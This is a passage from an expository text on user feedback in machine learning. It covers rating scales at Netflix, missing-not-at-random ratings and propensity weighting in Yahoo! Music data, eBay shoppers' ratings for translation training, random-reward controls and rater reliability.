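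Timers also make a like depend on patience as well as enjoyment, because users can get the next song sooner by disliking the current one. Timers reduce rating inflation but may introduce a bias against songs that people hear when they are in a hurry.

Shahout and colleagues did not measure whether the timers led to better recommendations. They did find that users rated songs higher when a personalised algorithm chose them than when the algorithm ignored users' tastes, so a song's average depends on who hears it. Among songs with similar earlier ratings, those shown more often by the personalised algorithms later received higher averages. A system that treats the average as a measure of quality may then recommend these songs more widely, to people who have less reason to like them.

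### Netflix replaces stars with thumbs

In April 2017 Netflix replaced its five stars with a thumbs up and a thumbs down, mainly because it wanted more ratings from its 94 million subscribers, as Liedtke reported in *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* (2017).

According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, over a year of testing had shown that many members were confused about what the stars did. People were used to rating as reviewers, because stars on shopping and review sites contribute to a public average, but Netflix used them to personalise each member's suggestions. Members understood that a thumb would teach the system about their own tastes, and ratings activity tripled in the tests (a 200% increase). The 2016 test included hundreds of thousands of users, according to Samuelson's *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down* (2017).

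Netflix also doubted the validity of its star ratings. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes Todd Yellin, Netflix's vice president of product, on the gap between people's ratings and their viewing. His example was someone who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film. Such ratings describe what a person admires, which is a poor guide to what they will watch on an ordinary evening, even if the ratings are sincere and consistent.

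Reducing five options to two does not close this gap, because a viewer who admires the documentary can still give it a thumbs up. The new meaning of the buttons may do more to close it. Netflix told members they could use a thumbs up to ask for similar suggestions and a thumbs down to remove the title from their homepage. A rating is therefore partly an instruction to the system, and a thumbs down can come from someone who thinks a film is good but does not want to see it again.

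Netflix reported the rise in the number of ratings but gave no figure for how much recommendations improved. When it launched the thumbs, it also replaced the predicted star rating beside each title with a percentage match, so comparing ratings from before and after would mix the effects of the new scale and the new display.

With only thumbs up and thumbs down, Netflix members could no longer distinguish a film they loved from one they liked. In 2022 the company partly restored this distinction by adding a third button, Double Thumbs Up. Netflix's *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations* explains that members' feelings can go beyond like or dislike, and that the new button allows more specific suggestions.

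### What each scale costs the user

A simpler scale might bring in more ratings because it takes less effort. In *Rating*, Sparling and Sen measured this effort with an online survey that 348 people completed in February 2010. Each participant used four scales: a single "like it" button (a unary scale), thumbs up or down, five stars, and a 100-point slider. They rated films from memory and judged the helpfulness of product reviews after reading them.

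| Scale | Seconds per film | Seconds per product review | Items rated | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like button | 3.12 | 13.59 | 39.4% | 2.78 |
| Thumbs | 3.91 | 15.47 | 73.9% | 3.48 |
| Five stars | 4.09 | 16.39 | 69.5% | 4.17 |
| Slider | 5.13 | 17.06 | 67.9% | 2.56 |

The times are averages over all items on a page, including those participants skipped. The like button has a low share of rated items because people who dislike a film can only leave it unrated, which looks the same as never having seen it.

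Finer scales took longer overall, but the difference between thumbs and stars was not statistically significant. The slider took 64% longer than the like button for films. The scale mattered proportionally less for product reviews because reading took up most of the time. Sparling and Sen also measured mental effort by asking participants to click a separate button whenever it turned red. Participants clicked it fastest when they were rating with the like button, but their response times did not differ clearly among the other three scales.

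Participants gave ratings at the ends of a scale faster than ratings in the middle. This suits Amatriain and colleagues' proposal to ask users to repeat ratings, because the extreme ratings they found most worth repeating are also the quickest to give.

Thumbs saved participants less than a fifth of a second per film and led them to rate about 6% more items than stars did, so saved effort seems unlikely to explain why ratings tripled at Netflix. Netflix's own explanation, that members now understood what rating was for, fits better. Effort may still matter more at Netflix than in the survey, because survey participants had agreed to rate things and earned points for doing so quickly, whereas Netflix members can ignore the buttons. Participants also liked stars best, even though they rated more items with thumbs.

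### When more ratings make up for a coarser scale

To compare scales, a developer needs to know how much information each rating gives about a person's preferences. Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) measured this in bits in *How Many Bits Per Rating*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. They could not observe preferences directly, so they calculated how much information one rating gives about a second rating of the same film by the same person. If the person's taste has not changed and the errors in the two ratings are independent, this is a lower bound on the information a single rating gives about the preference.

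In an analysis of the repeated ratings that Cosley and colleagues had collected on MovieLens, each rating carried 0.423 bits of information on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale of half-stars. Going from two points to six nearly doubled the information, but going to ten added nothing, presumably because users' inconsistency hid the finer distinctions.

If the ratings concern different films and their information simply adds up, a coarser scale is worth adopting when

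number of coarse ratings × bits in each > number of fine ratings × bits in each

Thumbs break even with the ten-point scale when users give 0.813/0.423, or 1.92, times as many ratings. The table compares 100 ratings on the ten-point scale with three possible responses to switching to thumbs.

| Ratings collected | Total information |
|---|---|
| 100 on the ten-point scale | 81 bits |
| 106 thumbs, the increase in Sparling and Sen's survey | 45 bits |
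| 192 thumbs, the break-even point | 81 bits |
| 300 thumbs, the increase in Netflix's test | 127 bits |

The change yields 56% more information if the number of ratings triples, but loses almost half the information if the number rises by only 6%. Netflix's old scale had five whole stars, so its break-even point may differ, but a tripling leaves a wide margin for that difference.

The result depends on why people give more ratings. If they spend a fixed amount of time rating, the finer scale is better. Kluver and colleagues estimate that the ten-point scale yields 0.188 bits per second and the two-point scale 0.108. Thumbs are better only if more people rate because of them, or if people keep rating for longer. New raters are especially valuable because a recommender system has little information about someone who has never rated anything, whereas the hundredth thumb from a frequent rater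 adds less than the calculation assumes.

Inflation also reduces the information in each thumb. If 95% of thumbs point up, each contains at most 0.29 bits, and a platform would need at least 2.8 times as many ratings to match the ten-point scale's 0.813 bits per rating. But a platform loses little by removing options that people rarely use. Sparling and Sen note that when YouTube changed from stars to thumbs, ratings of two, three and four stars made up only 5% of the total.

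## Missing ratings: the Yahoo! Music survey

If most ratings on a platform are high, its users may like nearly everything there, or they may like little of it and mainly rate what they like. A developer can't tell which is true from those ratings alone and has to ask users to rate items they did not pick.

In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) surveyed listeners of LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service. Listeners could rate each song from one to five stars, and their ratings influenced what LaunchCast played them. In August and September 2006, 35,786 people joined the study through a link in the player. They answered questions about their rating habits, then rated ten songs that the researchers picked at random from a set of 1,000. They could play a 30-second clip of each song before rating it. The main analysis covers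 5,400 participants who had already rated at least ten of the 1,000 songs while using the service.

### Chosen songs and random songs

Participants gave four or five stars far less often to the random songs than to the songs they had chosen to rate. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives counts for the public version of the data. By those counts, about 40% of the chosen ratings and 9% of the random ones were four or five stars. The chosen ratings in that version include ratings from 10,000 listeners outside the survey, but Marlin and colleagues also found a very large gap among the 5,400 participants alone.

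The gap between the survey and radio ratings came mainly from which songs received ratings, rather than from people rating more harshly in the survey. In about 1,700 cases, the same person had rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well.

The survey also asked listeners how often they rated a song, depending on what they thought of it.

| Opinion of the song | Rate it very often | Rate it infrequently or never |
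|---|---|---|
| Hate | 78% | 10% |
| Don't like | 64% | 13% |
| Neutral | 37% | 37% |
| Like | 73% | 2% |
| Love | 94% | 1% |

About 65% said that their preferences affected whether they rated a song. A later paper by the same group, *Recommender Systems* (2011), attributes the dip in the middle to LaunchCast's design. Rating was the only way to influence the choice of songs, so listeners had a reason to rate songs they loved or hated and little reason to rate the others. An interface can therefore affect which items users rate as well as the ratings they give.

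Using 400 of the participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated the chance that a listener had rated a song, given the number of stars the listener would give it. The chance was 1.4% for one-star songs, 1.1% for two stars, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. The listeners who said they rated hated songs very often could still be right, because they were describing songs they had heard, while the estimates cover all 1,000 songs, and LaunchCast probably played people few songs they hated. The missing ratings therefore depend on what LaunchCast played as well as what listeners chose to rate.

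### Missing at random and missing not at random

Ratings are missing at random if the chance that a rating is absent depends only on data the developer has observed:

P(which ratings exist | all ratings) = P(which ratings exist | observed ratings)

They are missing not at random if that chance also depends on the values of the missing ratings themselves.

Ratings can be missing at random and still leave an unrepresentative sample. Suppose LaunchCast picked songs using only a listener's earlier ratings, and the listener rated every song it played. Most of the ratings would be high, but they would be missing at random, because the earlier ratings would fully explain the selection. If the listener instead did not rate songs they felt indifferent about, the ratings would be missing not at random. Marlin therefore cautions in a doctoral thesis on the same data that the gap between the two distributions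 is not conclusive by itself. The evidence also includes the listeners' own reports.

Bayes' rule shows what a model learns from volunteered ratings:

share of volunteered ratings with value v = share of all ratings with value v × chance of rating at value v / overall chance of rating

The first factor on the right describes what people like, and the second describes when they respond. A model fitted only to volunteered ratings learns the product of the two, and the developer cannot separate them without further assumptions or other data.

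Developers usually train a model on some of the volunteered ratings and test it on the rest. This doesn't reveal the problem, because users chose which songs to rate in both sets. Marlin and colleagues imagine a service where people rate only songs they think are worth five stars. A model trained on those ratings would predict five stars for every song and have no error on the test set, even if every unrated song deserved one star.

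*Response Aware Model-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2012) reports a milder version of this in the Yahoo! data. A standard model that ignored the missing ratings had the lowest error on volunteered ratings. But on the random songs, two models that accounted for users' decisions to rate had errors 4.1% and 4.9% lower than the standard model's.

Marlin and colleagues had obtained a much larger gain by adding their estimates of how likely users were to rate a song to a simple prediction model. On random songs, the average gap between predicted and actual ratings fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. When the model had to learn those likelihoods during training, with the estimates only as a guide, it still beat the standard model, but its error stayed well above 0.71. Most of the benefit depended on the random ratings from 400 people.

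### Weighting each rating by its propensity

Propensity weighting corrects for selection without a full model of users' tastes. Suppose a developer wants to know the average value of N outputs. Let y_i be the rating that output i would receive, p_i its propensity, and O_i a variable that is 1 if someone rates the output and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

(1/N) × Σ O_i × y_i / p_i

Since O_i is 1 with probability p_i, the average of each term is p_i × y_i / p_i = y_i, so the estimate averages to the true mean. An output with a one-in-ten chance of being rated counts ten times if it is rated, to make up for similar outputs that were not.

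Suppose 20 of 100 outputs are worth five stars and 80 are worth three. Users rate half of the five-star outputs and a tenth of the three-star ones.

| True value | Outputs | Propensity | Expected ratings | Weight of each | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 20 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 | 100 |
| 3 stars | 80 | 0.1 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

The raw mean of the 18 ratings is 74/18, or about 4.1 stars. The weighted mean is 340/100 = 3.4, which is correct.

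The estimate from a single round of ratings can still be far off. If 11 of the three-star outputs receive ratings instead of 8, which is quite likely, the estimate rises to 4.3 because the weights add up to 130 for only 100 outputs. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N gives 430/130, or 3.3. This self-normalised estimate is slightly biased, but in the example it reduces the standard deviation from 0.84 stars to about 0.13.

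Developers can use the same weights in training, by dividing the model's error on each rating by that rating's propensity.

### Tests against random ratings

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) first tested the estimates on film ratings after filling in every missing value. They then hid about 95% of the ratings, mostly low ones, and evaluated two deliberately flawed predictors. One predicted five stars for many one-star films, and the other predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films.

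| Average error, in stars | True | Raw estimate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-star films predicted as five | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
| Four-star films predicted as five | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The raw estimate ranked the worse predictor first, because so few of the one-star films it got wrong had visible ratings.

Their next test used the Yahoo! data. They calculated propensities from Bayes' rule:

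P(rated | r stars) = P(r stars | rated) × P(rated) / P(r stars)

Volunteered ratings supply both terms in the numerator, but the denominator requires ratings of randomly chosen songs. Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings, about 2,700, to estimate the denominator and tested on the rest. Weighting reduced the average error of a standard prediction method from 1.154 stars to 0.810.

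The researchers also collected a new dataset by asking 290 crowdworkers to find the coat they most wanted to buy in an online shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. This time the researchers estimated propensities from facts such as the worker's age group and the coat's colour, without random ratings. The average error fell by 7%, from 0.920 to 0.860, compared with 30% for the songs. The improvement may have been smaller because those facts explained little of why people looked at a coat, or because there was less selection bias to correct.

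### Where weighting fails

A company that chooses at random which advertisements to show knows each propensity exactly. When users choose what to rate, the company has to estimate the propensities, and *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey of the field, listed checking such estimates as an open problem. Rough estimates can still help. If the developer in the example mistakenly believed that raters respond to a fifth of the three-star outputs instead of a tenth, the self-normalised estimate would be 3.7, which removes over half of the raw mean's error.

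Schnabel and colleagues found that weighting never did worse than the raw estimate in their simulations, even with badly estimated propensities. But in those simulations, the chance that a user rated a film depended only on how many stars they would give it, as the estimation method assumed. Real propensities can also depend on things nobody recorded, such as whether a friend recommended the film. Researchers call this hidden confounding, and *PUID* (2026) still describes it as widespread.

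Small propensities make the estimates unstable. If raters responded to only 1% of the three-star outputs, there would be a 45% chance that none of the 80 received a rating, in which case the self-normalised estimate would be five stars. A single three-star rating would have a weight of 100, so one careless click could change the estimate substantially. Developers can cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but adds some bias.

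Weighting cannot correct for outputs that have no chance of being rated. If 40 of the three-star outputs never appeared on anyone's screen, the self-normalised estimate would be an estimate of the mean of the other 60 outputs, which is 3.7.

Doubly robust estimates reduce some of these problems by combining weighting with predictions. The developer predicts a rating ŷ_i for every output, then uses the observed ratings to correct the predictions:

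(1/N) × Σ [ŷ_i + O_i × (y_i - ŷ_i) / p_i]

Suppose the developer predicts 3.5 stars for all 100 outputs. The ten observed fives add 10 × 1.5 × 2 = 30 to the correction, and the eight threes add 8 × (-0.5) × 10 = -40. The total is -10, or -0.1 per output, which lowers the estimate from 3.5 to the correct 3.4. If 11 threes had been observed instead of eight, the estimate would be 3.25, much closer to 3.4 than the 4.3 from simple weighting, because the weights multiply small errors instead of whole ratings. With enough data, the estimate approaches the truth if either the predictions or the propensities are right, but this isn't guaranteed if both are wrong.

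Selection is a serious problem for chatbots too. Users may react only at the end of a chat, and explicit feedback often covers less than a few percent of interactions, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026). The paper groups interactions by topic and weights each topic by its share of all interactions instead of its share of the feedback. Suppose coding questions make up 80% of interactions but only half of the feedback. If 90% of the feedback on coding is positive and 60% of the rest is, then the raw share of positive feedback is 75% and the weighted share is 84%.

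In its basic form, this method assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to respond. According to the paper, dissatisfied users probably respond more often. If this is also true of people asking about code, the 90% is too low, and weighting the topics cannot correct it. The paper therefore adds a version with a separate adjustment for each topic.

Developers sometimes infer missing ratings from users' behaviour, for instance by counting a copied answer as a good one. But a satisfied user may not copy the answer, and *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that some answers are more likely than others to prompt such actions.

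### What a small random sample buys

In the example of the 100 outputs, the raw mean is 0.7 stars too high no matter how many such outputs the developer adds. Ratings of randomly chosen outputs don't have this bias, and the developer can use them without propensities or assumptions about why people respond. Individual values have a standard deviation of 0.8 stars, so the mean of n random ratings has a standard error of 0.8/√n. That is 0.57 stars with two ratings, which is less than the bias in the raw mean, and 0.08 stars with 100.

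Predicting what each person likes takes far more data. Liu and colleagues trained the same kind of model on different parts of the Yahoo! data and measured how often it ranked a song a person liked above one they didn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.563 with 5,400 ratings of randomly selected songs, 0.728 with 311,704 ratings of songs that users chose to rate, and 0.736 with both.

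Simply adding the random ratings to the training data therefore helped very little. Marlin and colleagues had reduced prediction error by 41%, and Schnabel and colleagues by 30%, with even fewer random ratings, which they used to estimate who rates what. However, the results use different measures. Lowering every prediction by one star could greatly reduce the average error on random songs, since people rated most of them poorly, but it would not change which song a system recommends. Part of the 41% and 30% reductions may come from a shift like this.

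The same caution applies to *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data* (2024). Every prediction method in the paper had a lower average error on the random Yahoo! ratings than on the chosen ones, despite having far fewer random ratings to learn from. But the paper tested each method on the same kind of ratings it was trained on, and random ratings may be easier to predict because so many are low.

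Random recommendations make a service worse because people dislike most of them. In an advertising dataset that Liu and colleagues used, people clicked on about 11% of the advertisements that the usual system chose and 0.9% of those it chose at random. They conclude that a platform can randomise only a small part of its traffic. A chatbot developer can instead let the system answer normally and pick at random which answers to ask users about. This interrupts some users but doesn't give anyone a worse answer. However, it provides no information about answers that the current system never gives.

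Even when ratings are requested at random, selection bias returns if only annoyed users respond. The Yahoo! survey avoided this bias in which songs were rated, since participants rated all ten, but not in who took part. Participants had volunteered by clicking a link, and the main analysis kept only those who had already rated at least ten songs. Listeners who never rate anything may have different tastes, and the survey has no data on them.

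## eBay's star ratings for machine translation

eBay asked shoppers to rate its machine translations of product titles, though a shopper may be unable to read the original title. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) tried to train a translation system on these ratings in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, the first work of its kind outside simulations.

On eBay's Spanish site, shoppers saw Spanish translations of sellers' English titles. When a shopper moved the mouse over a title, the original appeared with five stars and an instruction to rate the translation. The product's picture was next to it. eBay did not explain what the stars meant, so a shopper could use them to rate the accuracy of the translation, the quality of the Spanish or the product itself.

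The data consisted of about 148,000 ratings of 69,412 titles. Two thirds of the titles had a single rating, and the others had about four each. The paper says that half of the titles had five stars, though its own count of 40,064 titles is 58%. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020), a thesis that covers the same work, the researchers received only aggregated ratings. They therefore could not adjust for generous or severe shoppers, or remove inconsistent ones.

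### Checking the stars against experts

Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Unlike the shoppers, they had written instructions that defined each number of stars, mainly by how much of the original's information the translation conveyed. Even so, they agreed little with each other. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.12:

kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

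Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the experts used all five ratings equally often, two of them would agree on 20% of titles by chance, and a kappa of 0.12 would mean that they agreed on about 30%. Kappa counts four stars against five as the same amount of disagreement as one against five, so the experts' ratings may have been closer than 0.12 suggests.

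The researchers then compared the experts' average ratings with the shoppers' using Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings rank the same items, from -1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation was -0.05. With 1,000 titles, chance alone typically moves it about 0.03 from zero, so there was no clear relationship.

Unreliable expert ratings would also lower the correlation, so it does not prove that the shoppers were wrong. If two sets of ratings measure the same thing and have reliabilities R1 and R2, their expected correlation is √(R1 × R2). The average of n ratings, each with reliability R, has a reliability of nR/(1 + (n - 1)R). As a rough approximation, suppose that 0.12 is the reliability of one expert's rating. The average of three experts' ratings then has a reliability of 0.29, and even perfect ratings from shoppers would have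 an expected correlation with it of only 0.54.

If shoppers were as unreliable as a single expert and each title had one rating, the correlation would be about 0.19. That is still well above the observed -0.05, so the experts' disagreement probably doesn't fully explain the result. The shoppers' ratings were either much noisier than the experts' or measured something else.

Three more annotators saw 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and said whether they agreed with each one. Their kappa on this easier task was 0.45. A majority of them agreed with 42.3% of the ratings, accepting mostly high ratings and rejecting mostly low ones. The sample was balanced, so it probably contained a higher proportion of low ratings than the full data. If so, the share of acceptable ratings on the site was higher than 42.3%.

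Some of the rejected ratings may have been reasonable. One title listed three bean varieties: Yellow Berggold, Purple King and Green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and moved "King" to the end, after "Top Crop". Shoppers gave it one star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The annotators judged the shoppers' rating incorrect.

*Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) describes the eBay ratings as too noisy to bring improvement. But random errors average out over tens of thousands of titles, so bias may have been a larger problem than noise. Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that the picture, the product or shoppers' satisfaction with the purchase could have influenced the ratings, and they could not rule out deliberately misleading ratings.

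A different interface might have helped shoppers who could not read English. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked people who knew only one of the two languages to decide whether a translation was good enough to share. People made better decisions when they also saw the translation put back into their own language, or a table of questions with answers drawn from the original and the translation. The tables helped most, while highlighting likely errors did not significantly help.

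### Learning from a log of old translations

Cursor's Tab feature learns from reactions to its current version. Companies are often reluctant to update a translation system this way, because unreliable feedback could make it worse while customers are using it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) recommends offline learning instead, in which a company logs each original text with its translation and rating, trains a new system on the log, and releases it only if it passes tests.

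eBay showed shoppers only the translation its system considered most likely, so the log contains no ratings of alternatives. Propensity weighting cannot make up for the missing ratings because shoppers had no chance of rating a translation they never saw. But different titles share words, so if translations that use a certain Spanish word tend to get high ratings, a system can learn to use that word more often.

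Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, developed a method based on this idea and gained up to 2 points of translation quality in simulations. For each small batch of logged translations, training increases

Σ rating × probability of the translation / sum of the probabilities in the batch

where the ratings run from 0 to 1 and the probabilities come from the model in training. Without the division, the model could increase the total by making every logged translation more likely, including those with one of the lowest ratings above zero. With the division, a poorly rated translation can gain only at the expense of the others in the batch. Kreutzer and colleagues also subtracted the average of earlier ratings from each rating, so that training made translations with below-average ratings less likely.

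The method compares ratings of different titles, so it is sensitive to differences between products. If shoppers rate titles higher when they appear beside attractive pictures, training will reinforce those translations whether or not they are accurate.

### Real stars and shuffled stars

Kreutzer and colleagues started with a model trained on 2.7 million translated sentences, none of them product titles. They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely translations match the wording of human ones. To find out whether the stars contained useful information, they trained the model once on the real ratings and once on the same ratings shuffled randomly among the translations. Shuffling keeps the titles, the translations and the distribution of stars, but removes any connection between a translation and its rating.

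| Reward | BLEU with real rewards | BLEU with shuffled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers' stars | 28.19 | 28.19 |
| Simulated ratings | 30.19 | 28.20 |

The starting model scored 28.38, so training on the stars did not improve it, and the real stars were no better than the shuffled ones. Simulated ratings, made by comparing each translation with a human one, raised the score by 1.81 points. Shuffling them removed the gain, so the training method could learn from good feedback.

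The simulation was an easy test because its rewards were based on the same measure as the final score. Shoppers' ratings could reflect something they care about that BLEU does not measure. The control therefore shows that this method could not use the stars to improve BLEU, but it does not show whether the stars were random or consistently measured something other than translation quality.

A method that used a reward model did no better. The researchers trained the reward model on the star ratings, but its predictions had a correlation of only 0.12 with held-out ratings. The translation model's predicted reward then rose by 1.49 points, from 53.93, while BLEU barely changed, at 28.41. The translation error rate, which is the number of edits per 100 words needed to match a human translation, rose from 57.6 to 64.3.

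Kreutzer tested the reward model by deliberately damaging translations. Shuffling the words lowered the average predicted reward by only 0.6 points, although BLEU fell to 4.87. Leaving the title in English slightly raised the predicted reward, and an empty translation still received a predicted reward of 28.89. Because most ratings were high, the reward model had learned to predict fairly high ratings for almost anything.

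### Five-star titles and random titles

Another way to use the ratings is to keep only the five-star translations and train the model to imitate them. Kreutzer and colleagues combined imitation with a reward for translations similar to the logged ones, which raised BLEU from 28.38 to 34.35. The gain looks like strong evidence that the stars were useful after all.

But a random selection of the same number of logged translations gave 34.16, and using all the logged translations gave 34.47. The differences between the three results were not statistically significant. The translations came from eBay's production system, and the new model learned the vocabulary and style of product titles by imitating them, regardless of how shoppers had rated them.

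Five-star titles made up 55% of the random selection, so the comparison could have missed a small benefit from filtering. Training on only low-rated translations would have been a better test. Even so, training without the stars produced nearly all of the roughly six-point gain.

### When uninformative rewards improve a model

A control with uninformative rewards is useful because reinforcement learning can improve a model for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), Choshen, Fox and colleagues trained a translation model with a reward based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they gave every translation a reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

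Training may have mostly strengthened words that the model already considered likely. The model learns from translations it samples itself, so it rarely tries unlikely words. If every sample earns the same positive reward, the likely words can become even more likely, and this alone may improve the score.

Rewards matter more when the model has something new to learn. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) adapted a model to an unfamiliar kind of text. Informative rewards raised BLEU from 20.35 to as much as 27.08, while a constant reward gave at most a negligible gain, even after they adjusted the training settings. On text similar to the model's original training data, no method gained much, which may explain why a constant reward had seemed just as good.

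The same problem has since appeared in the language models underlying chatbots. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a set of mathematics problems by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards helped models from other families little or made them worse. One proposed explanation is that Qwen's training data already contained the test problems. When researchers gave Qwen the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another proposed explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm amplified a useful habit the model already had.

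The effect of random rewards also depends on the exact model and the training data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two saved versions of the same model on identical answers with identical random rewards, and one gained more than the other. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), random rewards on a broad range of prompts severely damaged a model's abilities. A developer therefore can't rely on another project's control and has to run a new one, training the same model on the same data with the rewards shuffled.

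### Using shoppers' own search words

Kreutzer and colleagues also tried implicit feedback from eBay's search engine. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the search into English, found matching products and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay saved the search with the title and its translation. The researchers removed cases where the search had probably gone wrong, which left 164,065 examples, or 15% of the original log.

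The reward is based on query recall, the share of the shopper's search words that appear in the translated title. For example, one shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock). The translation contained "bicicleta" but used "cerradura", another word for lock, instead of "candado", so its query recall was 50%.

Shoppers' search words avoid several problems with the star ratings. Shoppers type their search before they see the translation or the picture, and they have a reason to choose words that describe what they want. Researchers can also use the search words to score any new translation of the title, whereas a star rating applies only to the translation the shopper saw.

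Rewarding the model only for search words would have taught it to write nothing else, so the researchers also trained it to imitate the logged translations. The table includes a model trained without the search words, to show their effect. This model imitated the same logged translations but was rewarded for similarity to them instead.

| Training | Query recall | BLEU | Translation error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
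| Starting model | 46.0% | 28.38 | 57.6 |
| Logged translations only | 63.2% | 34.39 | 47.9 |
| Logged translations and search words | 68.1% | 34.52 | 46.9 |

Query recall rose by 22.1 percentage points, but 17.2 points came from exposure to the logged translations. The search words added the other 4.9. Some improvement was to be expected, because query recall is closely related to the reward. The test used new searches, so the model had at least learned which words shoppers prefer in general.

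The search words added only 0.13 points to BLEU, out of a total gain of 6.14. The original paper treats this difference as significant, but Kreutzer's thesis reports that it is not. The error rate fell by one more point, which may be a small real improvement. Almost all of the gain in translation quality therefore came from seeing product titles, as in the experiment with five-star titles.

With this reward, the model learned to translate "brushes" in the title of a make-up brush set as "brochas", the word in shoppers' searches, instead of "pinceles". But it mistranslated "foundation" in the same title as "fundación", which means a charitable institution. No search in the example contained a word for foundation, so the reward gave the model no reason to avoid the mistake.

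### Thirty recruited raters

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether more reliable ratings would work better. They recruited 30 university students fluent in German and English. Sixteen of them rated 800 English translations of sentences from German talks on a five-point scale. The other 14 saw the same translations in 400 pairs and either chose the better one in each pair or stated no preference. Both groups judged a quarter of their items twice.

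The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike Fleiss' kappa, it gives large differences between the five-point ratings more weight than small ones.

| Agreement (alpha) | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, after standardising | 0.28 | - |
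| Between raters, after removing inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Within one rater, on average | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Like people who rate films twice, the students often contradicted themselves. They were somewhat more consistent when comparing translations, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant.

Standardising corrects for raters who use the scale differently. The researchers subtracted each rater's average from that rater's scores and divided the result by the rater's standard deviation. If a generous rater averages 4 and a severe one averages 2, a 4 from the first and a 2 from the second both become 0. This works well when everyone rates the same translations. If one rater saw better translations than another, standardising would also remove that difference in quality.

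The researchers removed raters who agreed too little with their own earlier answers, which left 8 of the 16 people who gave ratings and 5 of the 14 who made comparisons. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence later cited the resulting figures, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons, as evidence that five-point ratings are more reliable for translation. However, the advantage appeared mainly after this filtering, which used a different cut-off for each group. When the researchers instead removed the translations that people disagreed about most, comparisons scored slightly higher, at 0.35 against 0.32.

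They then trained reward models on the students' judgments and used them to improve a translation model that had not been trained on talks.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.0 |
| Ratings used directly as the reward | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.1 |
| Reward model trained on ratings from consistent raters | 28.1 |
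| Unlimited rewards calculated from human translations | 32.5 |

The best result was a gain of 1.1 points from ratings of only 800 translations. A reward model trained on simulated ratings of the same translations scored almost as high, at 28.2, so errors in the students' ratings did little harm. Removing inconsistent raters greatly increased agreement but did not improve the final translations. One likely reason is that averaging over 16 people had already removed most of the noise. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.28, the formula for the reliability of an average gives 0.86 for 16 ratings, compared with 0.44 for two.

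To prevent overfitting, Kreutzer and colleagues trained the reward models on the 800 translations plus 90,000 translations of other texts with automatically calculated scores. About 80% of the training examples came from the added translations. They did not report results for a reward model trained with shuffled student ratings, so it is uncertain how much of the 1.1 points came from the students. Ratings worked better than comparisons, which suggests that the form of the feedback made some difference, but the automatic scores also took a different form in each case.

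The study differed from eBay's in several ways that could explain its better result. The raters knew both languages and judged sentences instead of strings of keywords, and the researchers had chosen pairs of translations that differed clearly in quality. Each translation also received many more ratings. eBay could have matched this by asking many shoppers to rate the same few hundred titles, then trained a reward model on the average ratings. Averaging would have reduced the noise, but not any bias from the products or their pictures.

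## People who train an agent live

eBay's translations stayed the same whatever shoppers thought of them. When a person watches an agent and rewards it as it acts, the agent changes in response and the person sees the change. The person can correct a mistake within seconds, but their feedback also starts to depend on how well the agent already behaves.

### Cobot and its 254 trainers

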